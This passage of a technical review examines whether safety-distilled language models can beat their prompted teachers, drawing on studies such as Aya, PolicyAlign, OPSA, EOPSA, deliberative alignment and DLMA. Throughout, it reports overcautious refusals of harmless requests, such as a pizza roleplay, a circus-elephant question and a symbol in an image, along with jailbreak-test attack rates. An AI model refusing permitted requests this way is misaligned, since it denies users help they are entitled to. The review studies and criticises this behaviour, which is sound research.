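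A filter that scores only safety can still favor a needless refusal. Touvron and colleagues report an example, without remarking on the problem, in a separate experiment that varied the amount of safety data in training. One prompt asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The model trained without safety data accepted, and its answer scored 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. The model trained with all of the safety data declined, calling the topic unprofessional, and its answer scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. Meta's filter would have chosen the second answer, but it was used only on adversarial requests, so a request like this should not have reached it.

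The same experiment measured how often the models refused legitimate requests. The rate rose with the amount of safety data but stayed near 0.05% on ordinary requests. It was much higher on 210 harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as one for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. These figures reflect safety training as a whole, not distillation alone.

### A student that scored better than its teacher

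In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) distilled a safety prompt into Aya, a 13-billion-parameter model that follows instructions in 101 languages. The teacher was an early version of the model called Aya Beta. The prompt asked whether a request was harmful and, if so, told the model to explain that it does not engage in such requests. The researchers machine-translated the prompt into each language.

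The researchers used the prompt only with requests they knew to be harmful, because it could cause problems with other requests. Such prompts can make a model refuse harmless requests. This one also raised the probability of toxic text by around 19% when the model completed open-ended sentences about racial and gender groups, apparently because its list of forbidden qualities steered the model toward violence and crime. Distillation lets researchers choose which requests get the prompt, whereas a fixed prompt in a live service applies to every request.

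The training set contained 1,360 harmful requests per language, with one sampled answer to each. These answers made up either 0.5% or 3% of the data used to train the final model. For the test, GPT-4 judged the answers to 120 other harmful requests in each of 11 languages.

| Model | Average | English | Zulu | Scottish Gaelic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Beta, no prompt | 78% | 85% | 60% | 69% |
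| Aya Beta with the prompt (teacher) | 12% | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| Aya, no safety distillation | 82% | 83% | 65% | 71% |
| Aya, 0.5% safety data (student) | 11% | 4% | 26% | 31% |
| Aya, 3% safety data (student) | 5% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

With 3% safety data, the student gave a smaller share of harmful answers than the teacher in ten languages and the same share in Italian. With 0.5%, it roughly matched the teacher on average but did worse in six languages, including Zulu and Gaelic, the two with the least training data. So even when the averages agree, how closely a student matches its teacher can vary a lot between groups of users.

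Human raters confirmed that the distilled model was safer than the undistilled one in English, Arabic and Hindi, with harmful answers falling from about 90% to between 4% and 11%. They did not rate the prompted teacher, so the evidence that the student was safer than its teacher comes only from GPT-4's judgments. Üstün and colleagues found that GPT-4 slightly underestimated harm.

The improvement had some drawbacks. The student with 3% safety data lost between 0.2 and 3.2 points on general benchmarks, and its refusals were often repetitive and very apologetic. On 200 ordinary requests, human raters preferred the undistilled model 36% of the time and the student 28%, and rated the rest as ties. In an informal check of the student's English and Turkish answers, one refusal was arguably unjustified.

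The student may have scored better than its teacher partly because the final Aya was a different model from Aya Beta, trained on more data, including labeled examples of toxic comments. On a test of recognizing toxic text, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the student scored 86.8 and Aya Beta 76.5. Recognizing harm better may have helped the student learn when to refuse. Without distillation, however, the newer model gave slightly more harmful answers than Aya Beta, so it was not safer to begin with.

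The student had also trained on 400 requests from AdvBench, the collection that supplied the test requests, while the teacher had only the general instruction in its prompt. Another possible explanation is that the student learned from all the languages together. If the teacher answered a request in Gaelic, it had probably refused the same request in most other languages, so the refusals could outweigh the error in the student's training. Imitation itself would then have made the student safer, but the researchers did not test for this.

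Filtering explains little of the difference. The researchers discarded about 3% of the teacher's answers for being too short, too long or too repetitive, without checking whether they were safe. If 12% of the training answers were harmful, as in the test, then even if all the discarded answers were harmful, about 9% of the remaining ones would be too, compared with 5% of the student's answers.

Aya therefore does not clearly show a student becoming safer than its teacher by imitation alone. A fairer test would compare the student with the final Aya model using the safety prompt, but the published results include the prompt only with Aya Beta.

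## Have recent self-distilled models beaten their teachers on safety tests?

Some have, but few of the 2026 studies published the scores needed to show it. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case, in which four models were trained to follow a safety policy without having it in their prompts. Each student gave fewer harmful answers than the original model did with the policy in its prompt, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Liu and colleagues report students that beat a teacher given extra information, but they give only a ratio between the two. Fu and colleagues made five models much safer but did not list the teacher's scores beside the students'.

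The figures below are percentages and are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different tests. Both teacher figures for Liu and colleagues are estimates, explained later.

| Study and model | Harmful answers: original | Teacher | Student | Harmless requests refused: original | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 19.3 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
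| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 29.1 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 28.8 | 12.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 23.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 17.6 | 9.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6 | about 19 | 8.9 | 0.2 | not reported | 6.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 28.6 | about 3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | not reported | 6.2 |
| Fu and colleagues, average of five models | 54.1 | not listed | 12.5 | 0.7 | not listed | 7.0 |

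### A fixed prompt against the model trained on it

Aya's student and teacher were different versions of a model, which made their scores hard to compare. Wu and colleagues started their student and teacher from the same parameters. Their teacher's prompt is a single policy adapted from a risk guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a developer could keep using it instead of distilling.

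To build the training set, a stronger language model writes requests that would violate the policy. For each request x, the model in training writes one answer with the policy in its context, y_T, and one without it, y_S. The researchers then compute

s(x) = ℓ(y_S | x) − ℓ(y_T | x),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student, without the policy, gives to an answer. A high score means that the student strongly prefers its own answer to the one it would write under the policy. The researchers keep the highest-scoring requests and train on them with the on-policy loop that Ye and colleagues described, using reverse KL for 50 steps of 128 answers each.

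The four models and four tests of harmful requests give 16 comparisons between the student and the prompted model. The student did better in 13, tied in two and did worse in one, by a single request out of 313. Nearly all of the difference came from WildJailbreak and Fortress, two collections of requests written to get past a model's safety training. On Fortress, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 61% of requests, the prompted model to 43% and the student to 15%. On plain harmful requests, the prompted models and the students both gave almost no harmful answers.

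Wu and colleagues also trained three of the models with four other methods, including imitation of safe answers and reinforcement learning. On these adversarial requests, every resulting model had a lower average rate of harmful answers than the prompted one. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was between 7.5% and 8.2% for the other methods, 7.0% for self-distillation and 19.3% for the prompt. Most of the advantage over the prompt therefore seems to come from training the behavior into the parameters, whatever the method. Self-distillation's advantage over the other methods was clearer on harmless requests, where its students refused least often.

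A better prompt might also have narrowed the gap, since the experiment tested only one general policy. The results could also be better in law, finance and medicine, where the researchers adapted professional codes of conduct into policies. On one test, the average harmfulness of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to unsafe financial requests fell from 4.3 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Several features of the training could have made the student safer than the prompted model. One is that the teacher also changed during training. After each step, the researchers replaced the teacher's parameters with a mixture of 99% old teacher and 1% current student. After 50 steps, the original parameters make up only about 60% of the teacher. The student was therefore imitating a changing prompted model, while the teacher scores in the table are for the original model with the prompt. It is unclear how much this contributed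 without a run that keeps the teacher frozen or a score for the final teacher.

Selecting the training requests explains part of the gain. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on randomly chosen requests, the student gave harmful answers to 26% of WildJailbreak requests and 28% of Fortress requests. With selected requests, the rates were 12% and about 16%. But even the student trained on random requests beat the prompted model, which had rates of 33% and 43%.

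The students probably refused fewer harmless requests than the prompted model because of the inputs chosen for training. As with Aya, the teacher was given only requests meant to be harmful, so the training data was unlikely to include many of its needless refusals of harmless ones.

A single classifier, Qwen3Guard, judged whether answers were harmful, and the results don't include repeated training runs, which weakens the evidence. Still, the same pattern appeared in all four models, and the gaps on the adversarial tests were often larger than ten points. The students were safer than the original models given this prompt, but not necessarily safer than the updated teacher they were imitating by the end of training.

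### Privileged teachers and the flip rate

In January 2026, Lee, Park and colleagues introduced ThinkSafe, a simpler method that relies on knowing which requests are harmful. The developer tells a model to refuse each harmful request and records its reasoning and answer. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, removes the unsafe answers. The model answers harmless requests without an extra instruction. The student then learns to reproduce the recorded text, so this is off-policy distillation with a filter.

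Fu and colleagues argue that such training spreads the training signal too evenly over the answer. They took 500 answers that a 0.6-billion-parameter model had written to harmful requests and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without a safety instruction. The probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens, especially at openings such as "Sure" and "Certainly", and much less after about the thirtieth. Their method, OPSA, trains the student on answers it writes itself, using a frozen teacher that is given extra context, so the corrections are strongest where student and teacher disagree most.

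The researchers trained five models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and compared OPSA with their own reproduction of ThinkSafe.

| Average over five models | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.1% | 0.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% |

OPSA had a better combined safety score than ThinkSafe on every model, by four points on average, and its students also scored three points higher on mathematics, science and programming. ThinkSafe did better on some of the separate safety measures. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its student gave harmful answers 1.1% of the time, against 1.9% for OPSA's. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, its student refused 4.6% of harmless requests, against 11.9% for OPSA's.

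Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on the student's own text. But the methods also differed in how they treated harmless requests. OPSA's teacher was told not to refuse them, while ThinkSafe collected ordinary answers without that instruction, which could account for some of the difference in over-refusal. For each model and method, the researchers also reported the training epoch with the highest combined safety score on these same tests, which makes both methods look somewhat better than they would on new tests.

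Comparing the students with their teachers is harder. Fu and colleagues show the teachers' attack success rates only in a chart for one test, HarmBench, but another of their measurements, the teacher flip rate, makes a rough comparison possible. For a context c and N harmful requests, it is

TFR(c) = (1/N) · Σ 1[answer i is unsafe without c and safe with c],

where the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The researchers use this number to choose a teacher before training. They had a language model write 30 possible safety instructions, and trained students of three models on a weak, a medium and a strong one.

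The teacher's attack success rate equals the original model's rate, minus the flip rate, plus the share of requests that the context turned from safe to unsafe. Omitting the last term underestimates the teacher's rate. Each student figure in the table is an average over four training sets, each with 96 harmful requests and a different number of harmless ones.

| Model and instruction | Flip rate | Teacher's attack success, estimated | Student's attack success |
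|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, weak | 11.0% | 72% | 73% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, medium | 71.3% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, strong | 77.5% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, weak | 19.0% | 44% | 42% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medium | 58.0% | 5% | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, strong | 66.3% | below 0 | 9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, weak | 9.0% | 79% | 76% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, medium | 35.0% | 53% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, strong | 54.3% | 34% | 35% |

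Six of the nine students were within four points of the estimate for their teacher, much as the ceiling argument predicts. One did considerably better than its teacher's estimate and two did worse. The estimates could be off by several points, since one of them is negative, which is impossible. The flip rate uses each model's most likely answer, while the other rates average over randomly sampled answers.

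More data may have made one of these students safer. In the main experiment, with 40,000 requests and the strong instruction, the R1-Distill student's rate on HarmBench fell to 25%, below the 34% estimated for its teacher. The smallest Qwen3 student reached 4.4%, too close to the 6% estimated for its teacher to tell which is safer.

The flip rate was a good guide to how safe the students became, but the evidence is weaker than the rank correlation suggests. Fu and colleagues report a correlation of −1.00 between flip rate and final harmfulness within each model, so a higher flip rate always went with fewer harmful answers. But each correlation is based on only three instructions, which would fall into that order by chance one time in six. The three models don't provide independent confirmation, because they all trained on the same three instructions, which ranked the same way each time.

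Like the attack success rate, the flip rate does not measure over-refusal. Between the weak and the strong instruction, the share of ordinary harmless requests that the students refused rose from 0.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3-0.6B, from 0% to 19% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 4.1% to 16.5% for R1-Distill-1.5B. These figures, from Fu and colleagues' detailed results, contradict their statement that stronger instructions brought no corresponding rise in over-refusal.

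### The claim of 137%

Liu and colleagues claim most directly that a student can surpass a privileged teacher. In their method, EOPSA, the frozen teacher is again given information about whether each request is harmful. But it corrects only part of each answer, skipping tokens unrelated to safety and later parts of the answer, where its corrections are unreliable.

The researchers limit the length of the student's training answers using a "teacher rescue rate", the share of answers begun by the student that the teacher brings back to safety, according to a judge. Every 50 steps, they set the limit to the longest of 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens at which the teacher rescues at least 75% of answers. In the run they describe, the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens at step 50.

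They then select individual tokens. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence, but 71% of those were unrelated to safety, such as a choice between two prepositions. Before training, a language model sorts examples into word lists. During training, the loss counts only tokens where the pair of most likely words from the teacher and student fits one of three patterns: a turn toward refusal, a shift toward examining the request, or explicit language about risk. In one example, the student's most likely next word in a story was "Then", while the teacher's was "But". For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average training answer contained about seven such tokens, compared with about 650 used in ordinary on-policy distillation.

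The resulting students were much safer than the original models. Averaged over four tests, the defense rate rose from 54.4% to 91.2% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 71.4% to 98.1% for Qwen3-4B, and from 45.2% to 96.1% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exceeded 99%.

Liu and colleagues compare the student with its teacher for only two of these models. They set the teacher's "safety gain" at 100% and report 137% for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and 103% for the 4-billion-parameter one. They don't define the ratio or give the teachers' scores. The most natural definition counts both gains from the original model:

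relative gain = (student − original) / (teacher − original).

If the percentages compare gains over the baseline, the smaller model's teacher scored about 81.2%, from 1.37 = (91.15 − 54.41) / (teacher − 54.41), and the larger model's teacher scored about 97.3%. If they instead compare raw defense rates, the teachers scored about 66.5% and 95.2%.

The first interpretation is more plausible. The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with ordinary on-policy distillation, and it reached 83.5%. A student that imitates every token should end up fairly close to its teacher, and 83.5% is two points from the first estimate but 17 from the second. The student is ahead under both interpretations, and only the size of its lead changes.

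The 4-billion-parameter model's lead of 0.8 points is too small to count as a win. It corresponds to about ten requests out of roughly a thousand, and no repeat runs are reported for the safety scores. The smaller student's ten-point lead is too large to dismiss as noise in the test.

Liu and colleagues also report a sign of improvement that doesn't depend on the ratio. By step 200, answers that the student began and the teacher finished were safer than answers the teacher wrote alone.

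The experiments with parts of the method removed suggest where the smaller student's lead came from.

| Training for Qwen3-1.7B | Defense rate |
|---|---|
| All tokens, long answers | 83.5% |
| All tokens, adaptive length | 86.1% |
| Selected tokens, no adaptive length | 89.2% |
| Selected tokens, adaptive length | 91.2% |

If the teacher scored about 81%, most of the student's lead over it appeared only after the researchers selected which tokens to train on. Which tokens they chose also mattered. With answers limited to 128 tokens, training on a random 2% of tokens gave a defense rate of 80.4%, training on the 2% with the highest KL gave 85.3%, and training on tokens from the word lists gave 90.0%.

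Liu and colleagues explain that the student learns the teacher's decision to refuse but not its hesitant, wordy style. The results fit this explanation. But the word lists contain outside judgments about which corrections matter for safety, so the student did not improve by imitation alone.

The smaller teacher's weakness also left its student room to improve. Even with a prompt stating that the request was harmful and had to be refused, this teacher apparently gave a harmful answer about 19% of the time. The larger teacher did so in only about 3% of cases, so its student had little to gain.

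Liu and colleagues do not report the teacher's over-refusal rate, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The teacher's prompt labeled harmless requests as safe and forbade refusing them, while the student had to judge from the request alone. A student that refused requests more often overall could therefore do better than its teacher on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones. Both Qwen students in the comparison did refuse more harmless requests than the original models, at 6.2% instead of 0.2% and 1.2%. The DeepSeek student's rate rose from 1.4% to 14.6%.

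If the teachers refused no harmless requests, the smaller student would be ten points better than its teacher on harmful requests and six points worse on harmless ones. The larger student would be less than one point better on harmful requests and six points worse on harmless ones. If both kinds of error count equally, only the smaller student would still beat its teacher overall.

The choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model) may also favor the student. The researchers write that they "select the optimal checkpoint for final evaluation" but don't say how. If they chose it by its test scores, the student had several chances to score well and the teacher had only one. Training ran for 200 steps with validation every 50, so there may have been about four checkpoints to choose from. Picking the best of four could easily produce a 0.8-point lead but is unlikely to produce a ten-point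 lead.

Llama Guard judged the final answers, and it is the only example the researchers give of a judge for the rescue rate. If they used it for both, it influenced training through the length limit, so the final test was not fully independent, though this influence is weaker than a reward for each answer. Three people checked the sorting of tokens and agreed with the word lists about 95% of the time on whether a token concerned safety. The researchers report no similar human check of whether the answers were harmful.

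The claim is therefore best supported for one small model whose teacher often failed to follow its instruction. Even for that model, the comparison covers only harmful requests and does not include a deployable prompt. EOPSA and OPSA had mixed results under adaptive attack, and refreshing EOPSA's teacher during training made the student safer but worse at reasoning.

### A student that copies too much caution

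Imitating a teacher can make a student safer but much less helpful. When Wen and colleagues distilled their safety principles into Qwen3-VL-4B, which accepts images and text, the student's helpfulness win rate halved on one test. On a second test, it fell from 50% to 22%, while the safety win rate rose only from 50% to 54%.

To find the cause, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 50 questions. The teacher's short, cautious answers were also more uniform and more often resembled refusals, and reverse KL pushed the student further in that direction. In one example, a user asked about training elephants for circuses. The original model described the methods and explained why experts consider them abusive. The student declined to help, then condemned the practice in general terms.

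The student was not repeating the principles. The overlap between the words in the teacher's extra context and the words in the student's answers never exceeded 0.08, on a scale where 1 means identical vocabularies. When Wen and colleagues removed the principles from 15% of the safety examples, the helpfulness win rate rose only from 21 to 22. When they kept the same data but replaced the teacher with a retrained one, the win rate rose to 81. This is strong evidence that the problem came from what the teacher was demonstrating.

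Wen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They place each possible answer on two axes, one for how expressive it is and one for how close it comes to breaking the rules. Training pushes back only when an answer crosses a limit on the second axis. If the axes are at right angles, this push leaves expressiveness alone. If they are not, the push also moves the answer along the first axis, by approximately

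change in expressiveness ≈ [ρ / (1 − ρ²)] · safety pressure,

where ρ measures how the axes are related. With ρ = 0, nothing is lost. With ρ = −0.5, each unit of safety pressure removes two thirds of a unit of expressiveness. The formula describes how over-caution could arise, but the explanation assumes that ρ is negative rather than measuring it in the model.

Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain kept the helpfulness win rate at 46, but the safety win rate stayed at 51, close to the original model's. This suggests that changing the loss alone cannot easily separate a teacher's useful caution from its excess caution.

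The proposed fix is to retrain the teacher, with the principles in its context, before distillation. For general requests, the teacher learns to keep giving the original model's answers. For safety requests, it learns from the answers of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. A judge selects the best of these answers, the small model rewrites them in its own style, and the researchers match their lengths to the original answers. A student distilled from this teacher had win rates of 78 for safety and 81 for helpfulness.

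On VLGuard, a safety test with images, the repaired student scored 81%, below the over-cautious student's 92% but above the original model's 70%. Some of the over-cautious student's high score evidently came from the caution that made it unhelpful. The repaired student also benefited from the larger models' answers, so self-distillation alone does not explain its improvement over the original model.

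Wen and colleagues describe this student as "breaking the teacher's ceiling" because it outscored the retrained teacher. But they tested the teacher without the safety principles in its context, although it had been trained with them there and had used them to score the student. The student therefore beat an unprompted version of its teacher, and this test doesn't establish whether it would beat the prompted version that supervised it.

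The repaired student could still be needlessly cautious. One user asked whether an object in a picture, a small square with an anarchist symbol, could promote drug use. The original model recognized the symbol and answered that it had no connection with drugs. The repaired student did not identify the symbol, said it could not tell whether the object was a drug, and gave the number for poison control. Wen and colleagues present this answer as an improvement. Their helpfulness scores come from two language models, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen model. Both also supplied answers for retraining the teacher, so they may have given higher scores to a student that resembled them.

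## Can filtering or contrasting outputs take the student past the prompt?

Filtering and contrasting outputs can both make the student safer than the prompted model, because each adds information that imitation alone leaves out. In filtering, a judge assesses each answer, so the student trains on a safer set of answers than the prompted model normally gives. Contrasting adds a second prompt, usually one that asks for bad behavior, and trains the student to favor the first prompt's outputs over the second's. In the most direct test of either method, GPT-4 preferred the student's answer in 47% of cases and the prompted model's in 18%. But filtering can pass the judge's mistakes on to the student, and contrasting can exaggerate other changes caused by the prompt.

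### What a judge adds

Llama 2-Chat and ThinkSafe both relied on filters, and the effect of one is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share h of the teacher's answers is harmful, and that the judge passes a share m of the harmful answers and a share s of the safe ones. The harmful share of the answers that remain is

hm / [hm + (1 − h)s],

which is lower than h exactly when m is lower than s. The judge can therefore be far from perfect, as long as it passes harmful answers less often than safe ones. The figures below are invented, for a teacher that gives harmful answers 12% of the time.

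| Judge | Harmful answers passed | Safe answers passed | Harmful share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 95% | 1.4% |
| Poor | 50% | 95% | 6.7% |
| Uninformative | 95% | 95% | 12% |
| Worse than chance | 60% | 40% | 17% |

A student that imitates the filtered answers exactly has the rate in the last column. With either of the first two judges, it is safer than its prompted teacher. The teacher would be about as safe if the same judge screened its answers in live use, so the student's advantage is that it doesn't need the judge after training.

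The last row is plausible when a weak model judges its own answers. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, had two early Llama models each choose the less harmful of two answers it had written, and trained preference models on the choices. On 2,000 pairs that people had labeled, the preference models agreed with the human choice 36% of the time with the 7-billion-parameter Llama and 46% with the 30-billion-parameter one, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that a small model may pick the worse answer because the question contains the word "harmful". With worked examples in the judging prompt, the larger model's figure rose to 57%. Judges have improved greatly since 2023, but they must still recognize harm in the answers that the teacher gets wrong.

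A developer without a judge can filter by agreement among the teacher's own answers. In *GATES* (2026), Stein, Huang and Goldstein gave a 4-billion-parameter model a source document for each mathematics question and sampled eight answers. They trained the student only on questions where at least four answers agreed, and only on the matching answers. The student's accuracy without the document rose from 46% to 62% on 50 new questions. Like always choosing the teacher's most likely answer, this filter removes random errors but not systematic ones.

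An outside judge makes systematic errors too, and these limit how much filtering can help. Suppose that 12 of every 100 teacher answers are harmful, 10 of them obviously and 2 in disguise. The judge passes every safe answer and catches 99% of the obvious harmful ones, but none of the disguised ones. After filtering, 2.3% of the training data is still harmful, nearly all of it disguised. Filtering again with the same judge cannot bring the figure below 2.2%. If that judge also grades the final test, the measured rate will be about 0.1%.

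### Deliberative alignment

The best-known method that combines a filter with context distillation is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o-series models. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes adding a filter and a reinforcement learning stage to context distillation. The developers start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and prompt it with the safety specification relevant to each request. The student learns the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. Before the student trains on this text, a judge model that can read the specification scores it, and the developers discard the poor examples. Afterward, they continue with reinforcement learning, using the same judge's scores as the reward.

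The teacher has a privileged context because it sees a specification chosen to match the request's category. The student has to recall the right rule as well as apply it. In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for a payment method the police cannot trace. o1 decodes the message, reasons that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better at avoiding harmful answers than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and more permissive with harmless requests. But the announcement does not compare o1 with a version that has the specification in its prompt, so it does not show that the student became safer than its teacher. It also does not separate the effect of the filtered data from that of reinforcement learning.

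The last step, reinforcement learning, has no teacher to imitate. It moves the student toward whatever the judge scores highly, so the student can go well beyond the prompted model, but the judge's accuracy limits how far. The same judge filters the data and supplies the reward, so if it wrongly approves a kind of harmful answer, such answers can survive the filter and then be rewarded. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, objects that this loop trains an AI on its own judgment without human feedback, which could entrench and enlarge any initial mistake. He considers the method effective for teaching a model a fixed set of rules, but not for ensuring that the model applies them as intended.

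There is a better way to use a specification than training a model on reasoning about it. In 2026, Anthropic reported that adding a stage called model spec midtraining before fine-tuning reduced harmful behavior by AI agents substantially more than a baseline using deliberative alignment, which trains on such reasoning.

### Errors that survive the filter

Harmful answers can also come from behavior the student learned before this training, which filtering the teacher's answers does not affect. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six students on the filtered reasoning of seven teachers. The teachers were separate reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the study tests training on filtered reasoning but not self-distillation.

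Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but they did not consistently produce safer students. This may be partly because the filter removes most of the harmful answers, which smaller teachers gave more often. The filter did not remove the smaller teachers' other weaknesses. When a 14-billion-parameter student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its performance on general tests fell by 48% to 57%.

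The students' remaining failures were partly random. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request and found that, for many requests where a single attempt had failed, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers also resembled the student's behavior before training, in that the student's internal activations at the last token were closer to the original model's for unsafe answers than for safe ones.

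The researchers used this pattern to select among the eight answers without a judge, by choosing the one whose activations differed most from the original model's. On three sets of harmful requests, this cut the attack success rate by 28%, 31% and 35% relative to a single answer. After reinforcement learning, it still cut the rate by 22%, 35% and 48%. Choosing the answer the model was most certain about raised the rate by 46% to 87%. So a model's confidence is a poor substitute for a judge, even when many of its errors are random.

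The selection rule requires eight answers for every request, and it lowered scores by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test. It also added little protection against an attacker who kept revising the request. In a test with up to eight rounds of revision, training alone reduced the attacker's success rate from 88% to 68% for one student and from 68% to 18% for another. Adding the selection rule lowered the first student's rate to 66% and left the second's at 18%.

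Llama Guard filtered the training answers, supplied the reward for reinforcement learning and scored the three main tests, so the reported rates would not count any harmful answers it consistently misses. Pathmanathan and Huang applied their selection rule only when the model answered requests, so their study does not show whether training a student on the selected answers would make it safer.

### Contrasting a good prompt with a bad one

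Contrasting outputs removes the need for a separate judge if the developer already knows which of two prompts should produce the better answer. In reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), a model answers each request twice, for example once with a prompt that asks for a "harmless" response and once with a prompt that asks for a "harmful" one. The developer labels the answer from the "harmless" prompt as better without checking it, and these labels replace the human choices used in RLHF.

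Some of these labels are wrong, because the good prompt sometimes produces the worse answer. The harmlessness labels matched those of a separate reward model trained on human choices 54% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 60% for the 30-billion-parameter one. The labels were still more useful than the smaller model's own judgments, because it could not reliably identify the better of the two answers it had written. When the researchers kept the pairs but had that model relabel them, GPT-4 preferred the student trained on the original labels 86% of the time. With the 30-billion-parameter model as the labeler, the figure was 55%.

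Yang, Klein and colleagues compared RLCD with ordinary context distillation using the same good prompts. With data from the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 judged the RLCD student's answer less harmful in 70% of 1,000 cases. Human raters had the two methods nearly tied over 200 cases, with average scores of 4.51 for RLCD and 4.49 for context distillation on a scale where 4.5 is a tie. With data from the larger model, GPT-4 preferred RLCD 65% of the time, and the human scores were 4.80 and 4.20. They did not test RLCD against the prompted model.

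Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, did run that test. Their method, DLMA, also begins with an answer a₁ written under a good prompt p₊ and an answer a₂ written under a bad prompt p₋. It then scores the pair for the request q by

R = log [π(a₁|p₊,q) / π(a₁|p₋,q)] − log [π(a₂|p₊,q) / π(a₂|p₋,q)],

where π is the original model's probability for the whole answer. R is high when the good prompt favors a₁ over a₂ much more strongly than the bad prompt does. With Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, the sign of R matched GPT-4's preference for 77% of pairs, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the same model which answer was better. The score worked only on text that the model had written. On answers from other sources, agreement fell to 54%.

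DLMA trains the student without a separate reward model. Let Δ be the amount by which training has shifted the student's log-probabilities toward a₁ and away from a₂. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(βΔ − β₁R),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers set β to 0.1 and β₁ to 0.2, and limited R to between −40 and 40. With these settings, a pair's loss falls below log 2 only when Δ exceeds 2R. R measures the full difference between the bad prompt and the good one, and the unprompted model normally lies somewhere between them. The loss therefore pushes for a larger shift than the good prompt produces. If R is negative, which suggests a mislabeled pair, the loss is already small and the pair has less influence.

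According to the DLMA paper, context distillation can in theory do no better than the original model with its prompt, but DLMA can. GPT-4 compared the 7-billion-parameter models on requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related questions.

| DLMA student compared with | Student preferred | Other preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 8% | 37% |
| Original model with the good prompt | 47% | 18% | 35% |
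| Context-distilled student | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| RLCD student | 43% | 25% | 32% |

The student led the prompted model by 29 points and the context-distilled student by 27. The paper's text describes the first lead only as exceeding 9%. The similar margins fit the prediction that plain distillation roughly matches the prompted model, though they come from separate comparisons.

This is good evidence that a student can outperform a deployable prompt without human labels, but narrower evidence about safety. Liu, Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to put harmlessness first but also to consider helpfulness and detail, so a fuller answer could win without being safer. The comparison does not give the rates of harmful answers or needless refusals. A more capable model with a detailed policy would also be harder to beat. The original model had learned to follow instructions but had no dedicated safety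 training, and the good prompt was only a short phrase asking for a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response".

### Extrapolating beyond the prompt

The same idea can be written as a small change to on-policy distillation. Let p(x|c) be the probability of an answer x with the prompt c, p(x) its probability without the prompt, and π the student. Minimizing the reverse KL from the student to the teacher is equivalent to maximizing

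E[log p(x|c) / p(x)] − KL(π ‖ p),

where the average is over the student's answers. The first term rewards answers that the prompt makes more likely, and the second penalizes the student for moving away from the unprompted model. Ordinary distillation gives the two terms equal weight. If the developer multiplies the reward by 1 + a, the best student becomes

π(x) ∝ p(x|c)^(1+a) / p(x)^a.

At a = 0, this is the prompted model. At higher values of a, the student moves further in the direction the prompt moved the model. Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sorry", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure", which leads to an answer. The table gives the probability of "Sorry" for five invented requests.

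| Request | No prompt | Prompt | Student, a = 0.25 | Student, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, usually refused with the prompt | 60% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Harmful, usually answered with the prompt | 1% | 10% | 17% | 55% |
| Harmful, prompt has no effect | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful, prompt backfires | 60% | 50% | 47% | 40% |
| Harmless, sometimes refused with the prompt | 1% | 10% | 17% | 55% |

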